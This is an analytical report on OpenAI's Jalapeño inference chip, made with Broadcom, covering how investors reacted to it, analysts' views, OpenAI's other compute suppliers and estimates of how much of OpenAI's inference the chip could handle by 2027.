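Beta measures how much a stock usually moves when the index moves. Google Finance listed Broadcom's beta as 1.21, which means the stock typically falls 1.21% when the index falls 1%. The investing app M1 later listed it as 1.49. The figure depends on the dates and method used to calculate it.

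From the close on June 23 to the close on June 25, Broadcom returned −0.33% and the S&P 500 −0.11%. With a beta of 1.21, the index explains −0.13%, which leaves an abnormal return of about −0.2%. The choice of beta hardly matters here, but the choice of index does:

| Index | Index's two-day return | Beta | Broadcom's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.11% | 1.21 | −0.2% |
| S&P 500 | −0.11% | 1.49 | −0.2% |
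| Philadelphia semiconductor index | +3.4% | 1 (assumed) | −3.7% |

Broadcom was worth about $1.81 trillion, so the first method implies that its shareholders lost less than $4 billion, and the last implies about $67 billion. The S&P 500 is the better comparison here because the semiconductor index rose mainly on the results of Micron, which makes memory chips, and Broadcom doesn't. On June 24 alone, the day of the announcement, both indexes were almost flat, and so was Broadcom during trading.

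An abnormal return of −0.2% is also too small to attribute to any particular cause. On June 23, before the announcement, the S&P 500 fell 1.4% and Broadcom's abnormal return was about −1.4%, seven times as large. Big daily moves were common at the time. The semiconductor index gained 87.8% between April and June, its best quarter in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). That averages about 1% per trading day.

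If we assume that Broadcom's abnormal return typically varies by about 2% a day, it would vary by about 2.8% (2% × √2) over two days. Researchers often call a move unusual only if it is at least twice the typical variation, or about 5.7% here. To reach that threshold, the announcement would have had to change Broadcom's value by around $100 billion.

Celestica's shares vary even more. Their beta was 2.02, according to a separate Google Finance page. MarketBeat (2026) reported that they fell 6.6% on June 23, and the S&P 500's fall that day explains less than half of this. If the shares had then risen 3% on June 24, the rise would have looked like a response to the new chip, but it might have been only a rebound that left them almost 4% below their price two days earlier.

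### Why a small move doesn't mean small news

A share price already includes what investors expect, so even an important announcement should move it only if part of the news is unexpected. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a working OpenAI chip is worth $50 billion to Broadcom and investors think there is a 90% chance of one in 2026. The share price then already includes $45 billion of that value. Confirmation that the chip works would add the remaining $5 billion, or about 0.3% of Broadcom's value in June, while news that it had failed would remove $45 billion, or 2.5%.

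By June 24, investors had known about the partnership and its schedule for eight months, and about the contract for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 since early June. The main news in the announcement was that samples worked. It did not include benchmark figures, which would have let investors estimate how many chips OpenAI might eventually want.

Even the 2027 contract is small for a company of Broadcom's size. At Tan's later estimate of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, it would bring in $26 billion to $39 billion in revenue. Assuming a third of that became profit, the contract would be worth $9 billion to $13 billion, or 0.5 to 0.7% of Broadcom's market value. The second and third generations of the chip could be worth much more, but investors already knew they were planned.

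The 2025 announcements were more surprising. Broadcom rose about 9% on September 5, 2025, the day after Tan reported the $10 billion order that the press wrongly attributed to OpenAI. Broadcom had also published its quarterly results, so the order wasn't the only cause. The mistake about the customer probably made little difference to the share price, because Broadcom would get the money whoever placed the order. But the order wasn't OpenAI's, so the rise is weak evidence of the value of OpenAI's chip.

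The October jump is better evidence. Lyall reports in *Broadcom rockets as OpenAI partnership signals new phase* that Broadcom's shares rose 9% on the day the partnership was announced, adding $158 billion and taking the company's value to nearly $1.7 trillion. Those dollar figures imply a rise of about 10%, so the two may come from different times of day. The S&P 500 rose about 1.6% that day, which explains around 2 percentage points of Broadcom's gain at a beta of 1.21. The remaining gain of about 7 points is far larger than any move that followed the chip's unveiling, even though the companies had signed only a term sheet for the racks in October.

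Investors reacted strongly to a small shortfall in the forecast Broadcom gave with its early June 2026 results. The company forecast $16 billion of AI chip revenue for the next quarter, 2% less than the $16.36 billion analysts expected, according to Miami Herald's *Broadcom, OpenAI deal hit as infrastructure costs take center stage*. By late June, its shares had lost more than 21%. Morningstar identifies another likely cause of the fall, investors' fear that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, would take some of Broadcom's work on Google's TPU.

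In November, Broadcom's shares rallied the morning after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. M1's quote from around that time shows them 4% above the previous close during trading. The move was much larger than the one that accompanied Jalapeño's unveiling, probably because fewer investors expected the resignation.

### What analysts made of the chip

Morningstar was among the most optimistic, estimating Broadcom's fair value at $650 per share, about 70% above the market price. It said investors were too worried about Broadcom losing business to competitors. It expected custom chips to take share from Nvidia's GPUs and eventually provide 25% of AI computing.

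Morningstar forecast $125 billion of AI revenue for Broadcom in 2027 and $200 billion in 2028. In September, Broadcom forecast about $345 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028 combined, slightly more than Morningstar's total of $325 billion. That supports Morningstar's revenue forecast but not necessarily the $650 valuation, which also depends on profit margins and on sales long after 2028.

TheStreet Pro's *Broadcom and OpenAI Make an AI Chip Splash with Jalapeño* argued that the timing of the first shipments supported the strong growth Broadcom had predicted for the second half of 2026. But few Jalapeño systems were planned for 2026, so that growth had to come mainly from other products and customers.

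Tan used the announcement to argue against depending on Nvidia. He told Axios that a company wanting to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU". He has a commercial interest in persuading customers to agree. OpenAI, which still needs Nvidia's chips, was more careful and called Nvidia a key partner.

Analysts quoted by Lyall had already described the October partnership as a challenge to Nvidia's dominance. But Nvidia can lose market share and still sell more. Suppose GPUs account for $90 of every $100 spent on AI accelerators, and custom chips then grow to 25% of the market. If total spending doubles, GPU sales rise from $90 to $150. They fall only if total spending grows by less than 20%. (The starting share and the doubling are hypothetical.) Morningstar's forecast is compatible with both a bad outcome for Nvidia and years of growth.

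The argument that Jalapeño threatens Nvidia is stronger for OpenAI's own data centers. Where electricity limits how many chips a site can run, power used for Jalapeño isn't available for GPUs. At the roughly $40 billion per gigawatt that Rasgon cited for a competitor, 1.3 gigawatts of GPUs would cost about $52 billion, which is the most Nvidia could lose in sales to the 2027 deployment. Nvidia would lose much less if other customers bought the GPUs OpenAI didn't need.

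The Miami Herald presented Jalapeño mainly as a response to the cost of AI. It cited projections of $1 trillion in capital spending by large technology companies in 2027, and $236 billion of AI-related debt issued in the first five months of 2026. Jason Vaillancourt of the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle wrote on the day of the unveiling that AI investment was starting to "collide with market discipline". A cheaper chip could make that investment more profitable. But if AI companies respond to high costs by buying fewer or cheaper chips, suppliers, including Broadcom, could lose revenue.

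Investors also had to consider whether Broadcom would keep OpenAI as a customer. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that Broadcom's shares fell in September 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that it was working with Samsung on future chips. Ehsan asked whether Samsung had taken any business from Broadcom. A move to Samsung's factories would take business from TSMC first. Broadcom would lose business if Samsung also took over the physical design or if OpenAI did more of that work itself. OpenAI hasn't announced either change.

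## Does Jalapeño free OpenAI from Nvidia and other suppliers?

Jalapeño gives OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia for some of its inference, but OpenAI still depends on Nvidia. Its commitments to other companies' chips continue to grow. On August 17, 2026, eight days before publishing Jalapeño's first results, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a planned data center campus in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips.

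### The full-stack argument

OpenAI calls its strategy "full-stack", meaning it wants to design every layer of its technology together, from data centers and chips to models and products. Richard Ho told Axios in June that Jalapeño gives the company "full stack control". In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer argued in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that better software gets more out of the hardware, and that hardware designed for OpenAI's own workloads makes its models faster and cheaper to run. Better models then attract more users, she argued, and OpenAI learns from their activity what to improve.

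Friar wants OpenAI to buy from many suppliers and design a layer itself only where that brings a real advantage. She describes Jalapeño as "a credible first-party path alongside the accelerators we use from other partners".

In June, OpenAI described the benefits as a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure makes serving cheaper, better and cheaper products bring more use and revenue, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this cycle than for others.

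The evidence is strongest for cheaper serving. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell in OpenAI's tests, though SemiAnalysis found it only about level with Rubin in tokens per dollar. A more efficient model can also cut serving costs. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached a new high on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. If every token cost the same, its output would cost less than half as much.

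Friar expects lower costs to increase use so much that total consumption rises, an effect called the Jevons paradox. Suppose a new chip halves the energy per token and OpenAI halves its prices. If customers use three times as many tokens, both energy use and revenue rise by 50%. If they use only 1.5 times as many, both fall by 25%. OpenAI hasn't published data on how much its customers' use changes with price. HotHardware cites OpenAI research in which the most active internal users ran more than 60 hours of Codex agent work in a day, but employees' use doesn't show what customers would pay for.

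If Friar is right about the Jevons paradox, Jalapeño may not reduce OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia. Each request would need less hardware, but OpenAI would serve so many more requests that it would need more hardware in total.

More use doesn't automatically bring more revenue either. PitchBook (2026) estimates that 910 million people use OpenAI's products without paying, and that inference for them costs about $2.9 billion. Cheaper inference would reduce that cost even if none of them subscribed. PitchBook also puts subscriber churn at 41%, so many paying users leave within a year. Revenue was already growing quickly before Jalapeño served any customers, from about $13 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts, to roughly $2 billion a month, according to a second 2026 PitchBook analysis.

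The weakest link is paying for infrastructure out of revenue. The leaked accounts show an operating loss of almost $21 billion for 2025, so investors and lenders have been paying for much of the expansion. From 2027, OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone requires $60 billion a year. That is two and a half times OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Jalapeño could improve these finances, but OpenAI can't yet pay for the chip's successors out of profit.

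### Where else does OpenAI get its computing?

OpenAI says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other partners widely, for inference as well as training. The table combines the Broadcom plan with figures from NVIDIA (2026), Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), Claw Times and Capacity.

| Supplier | Size of the commitment | Timing |
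|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, at the Ohio campus | 8 gigawatts | From 2028 |
| Broadcom, for Jalapeño and its successors | 10 gigawatts planned, 1.3 under contract | Through 2029 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | First named cloud provider starts in 2027 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 gigawatts, with an option on 1.25 more | 2026 to 2028, option through 2030 |
| Oracle | $300 billion | 2027 to 2031 |
| Amazon Web Services | $38 billion | Seven years |
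| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Through 2029 |

These commitments overlap because cloud companies fill their data centers with chips from Nvidia and other suppliers. Some commitments are also firmer than others. PitchBook counts about $1.2 trillion of infrastructure obligations, including those to Microsoft, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* gives around $665 billion of purchase commitments. The higher figure may include announced plans that aren't yet binding.

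Nvidia's agreements with OpenAI show how much such plans can change. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and an Nvidia investment of up to $100 billion. More than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief said the companies still had no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported.

Under the Ohio agreement, SoftBank's SB Energy will build and own the campus, and Nvidia will provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to take the remaining 3.75. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Nvidia's total obligation is capped at $105 billion. In return, Nvidia gets a site where neither AMD nor Jalapeño can compete with it.

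AMD gave OpenAI a different incentive, a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The full warrant would be worth about $16 billion for every $100 in AMD's share price. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD systems for six years. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that the first capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed now, according to Nexithon Technologies.

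Cerebras is to supply OpenAI with 250 megawatts of computing capacity each year from 2026 through 2028. Converge Digest notes that Cerebras disclosed the 750-megawatt agreement when it filed to go public. Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants that vest fully only if OpenAI buys 2 gigawatts.

OpenAI has also expanded its relationship with Amazon through Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to Peddie's *OpenAI builds its own AI silicon*. Nvidia remains OpenAI's largest GPU supplier.

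### How much could Jalapeño carry by the end of 2027?

OpenAI hasn't said how much of its computing it expects Jalapeño to provide. A rough estimate requires knowing how many gigawatts of Jalapeños and how many gigawatts of other chips will be running.

Jalapeño capacity will be at most the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027, and much less could be running by December because production ramps up late.

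The rest of the fleet is harder to estimate, because the largest contracts are in dollars. Nvidia puts total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, as Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports. Spread over the life of the equipment, with interest, electricity and a profit for the cloud provider, that might come to $14 billion a year. At that price, the estimate for the end of 2027 is:

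- Oracle's $60 billion a year rents about 4.3 gigawatts.
- Amazon and CoreWeave together add about 0.8.
- Cerebras will have delivered 0.5 if it keeps to its schedule.
- TensorWave may have about 0.4 running.

This adds up to 6 gigawatts. Including Microsoft's data centers and older GPUs would raise the total, while construction delays would lower it. The total excludes the Ohio campus because its first 800 megawatts are due in 2028.

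The estimate also assumes that half of the other chips do inference. If J is the power of the Jalapeños, R the power of the other chips and e Jalapeño's work per watt compared with theirs, then:

Jalapeño's share of inference = e × J ÷ (e × J + R ÷ 2)

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeños running | 0.4 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts | 1.3 gigawatts |
| Other chips running | 10 gigawatts | 8 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
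| Jalapeño's relative work per watt | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Share of all power | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| Share of inference | 7% | 20% | 39% |

The high case requires Jalapeño to arrive on time while other projects run late, so the low and middle cases are more likely. Even in the high case, other companies' chips would handle most of OpenAI's inference and all of its large training runs, which Jalapeño can't do. Jalapeño's share could rise quickly after that. If Hock Tan's forecast of more than 5 gigawatts for 2028 comes true and the other chips grow to 16 gigawatts, Jalapeño and its successor would use about 28% of the power.

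OpenAI also can't move every model to Jalapeño at once. TechInsights points out that business customers build their software around a particular model, so OpenAI has to keep older models running for a long time. The firm expects OpenAI to put new or heavily used models on Jalapeño and leave many existing ones on their current chips.

### Four possible gains

Lower cost is the reason OpenAI gives most often. At $24 billion of annual revenue and the 33% gross margin that PitchBook reports, OpenAI spends about $16 billion a year serving customers. If all of that is inference, and Jalapeño handles a fifth of the work at half the cost, OpenAI would save $1.6 billion a year and its gross margin would rise to about 40%. But if Jalapeño costs as much per token as Rubin, OpenAI would save nothing compared with buying Rubins. A large saving is plausible, especially once speculative decoding works on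 the chip, but nobody has demonstrated one in production.

Even if OpenAI installs few Jalapeños, the bargaining power they provide could be worth as much as the direct saving in the previous example, because a buyer with a good alternative can refuse a high price. Friar says a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline", and TechInsights also expects Jalapeño to help in negotiations with Nvidia. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the chips and systems for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would cost $170 billion. A 5% discount would save $8.5 billion, or $1.7 billion a year over five years, slightly more than the direct saving.

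There is no public evidence that Jalapeño has helped OpenAI get such a discount. AMD and Cerebras agreed to their warrants in 2025, before OpenAI had a working chip, so OpenAI already had considerable bargaining power from its size as a customer. Hong reports that Nvidia considered a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio campus before settling on $105 billion. That doesn't suggest OpenAI's position was improving, although investors' worries about Nvidia financing its own customers may explain the cut. Jalapeño is also a weak threat while demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. For training, OpenAI can threaten to use AMD's chips or Trainium, but not Jalapeño, which is an inference chip.

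Jalapeño's main benefit for supply security is access to Broadcom's share of TSMC's capacity, in addition to whatever OpenAI gets through Nvidia and AMD. But a custom chip doesn't guarantee delivery. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI had wanted more computing power sooner than Broadcom could deliver it. An internal target of the second quarter of 2026 had already slipped to the third quarter at the earliest.

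Data centers are also in short supply. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects are under construction. A 20-megawatt site could run about 16,000 Jalapeños, before accounting for cooling and electrical losses. Because Jalapeño is more efficient than Blackwell, OpenAI would get more work out of such a site with it, and that benefit is more dependable than a place in Broadcom's queue.

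OpenAI's clearest gain is control over the chip's design. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman talked to many startups before discussing a chip with Ho, he told Lorica. A startup's chip might have been cheap to run, but its maker would also have had to meet other customers' needs. With Jalapeño, OpenAI itself chose the balance of memory and computing speed and decided not to split the chips into separate pools for prefill and decode. Its researchers can also shape future models to suit the hardware. However, OpenAI still relies on Broadcom for the physical design, and Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's chip research. OpenAI also bears the loss if it guesses wrong about what its models will need.

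### Has the dependence just moved?

A critic could say that OpenAI has only exchanged one dominant supplier for several others. It can't simply switch to another company if Broadcom, TSMC or its memory supplier falls behind. In one respect this is worse than buying GPUs, because a customer who can't get enough from Nvidia can turn to AMD, but OpenAI has no other source of Jalapeño chips.

OpenAI says meeting demand "will require more compute from every available source". When Axios raised the question in August, Ho named Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD alongside Jalapeño. Using several suppliers reduces the risk from any one chip company failing to deliver. If Broadcom were late, OpenAI would still have most of its computing.

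Jalapeño does little to protect OpenAI from the risks that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom share, such as their reliance on TSMC. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company has an independent 5% chance of a serious disruption in a given year. The chance that all three have one in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if TSMC has a 2% chance of a long stoppage each year, OpenAI could lose new chips from all three about once in 50 years. Jalapeño does almost nothing to reduce that risk because TSMC makes it too. A later chip made by Samsung would help more, if OpenAI's discussions with Samsung lead to one.

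OpenAI also depends on its suppliers for financial support. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the Ohio project, and Broadcom wanted a commitment from Microsoft before financing Jalapeño's production. OpenAI would have more freedom to choose the hardware in its data centers if it could pay for them itself.

### How have other companies' chips done?

Most of OpenAI's large competitors have their own chips or are working on them. Google has gone furthest, since its TPUs handle training as well as inference and have outside customers. Amazon offers Trainium through its cloud service, and OpenAI is one of the users. Both companies still use Nvidia's processors, as Axios notes, so even successful chip programs haven't made them independent of Nvidia.

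Microsoft and Meta have had more trouble. Shan and colleagues conclude that neither program has succeeded, but that may be too harsh on Meta, because Tan reported production shipments of its chip in September. Being in production doesn't make a chip competitive with Nvidia's, though. Microsoft may end up installing OpenAI's design in its own data centers.

Axios reported in August that Anthropic had confirmed it was looking to build an in-house chip design team. The company already has large orders for Google's TPUs, so its own chip would probably add to its suppliers, as Jalapeño does for OpenAI.

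Shan and colleagues say first-generation chips are generally not competitive and call Jalapeño an exception. Its August results support that for the three models tested. But a custom chip also has to work reliably in large numbers and keep up with Nvidia's yearly improvements. Google has had a decade to show that it can do this, while Jalapeño's first samples haven't been tested on either. The second and third generations will be a better guide to whether OpenAI can rely on its own designs for a large share of its inference.

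### Will OpenAI sell or rent out the chip?

OpenAI has no plans to offer Jalapeño to other companies. Ho told Axios in August that OpenAI's own demand for the chip was so large that he couldn't foresee having any to sell. According to Roach, OpenAI said a month later that it would be busy with Jalapeño for "a good long time", but it left open the possibility of a wider rollout.

Microsoft may buy Jalapeño chips, but it would rent them back to OpenAI. Other companies will use Jalapeño only indirectly, when OpenAI runs their requests on it. TechInsights therefore doesn't consider the chip a direct competitor to Nvidia's products. Nvidia could lose some of OpenAI's orders to Jalapeño, but its other customers can't buy the chip.

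To sell Jalapeño to other companies, OpenAI would need spare chips, documentation, technical support and software that runs customers' models without help from its engineers. Customers would also want assurance that OpenAI wouldn't keep the best supply for itself. Sales would spread OpenAI's design costs over more chips, and lenders might offer better terms if someone else could use the hardware. Google used its TPUs only internally before renting them through its cloud, and OpenAI could do the same with a later generation of Jalapeño. For now, selling chips would leave fewer for ChatGPT and Codex.
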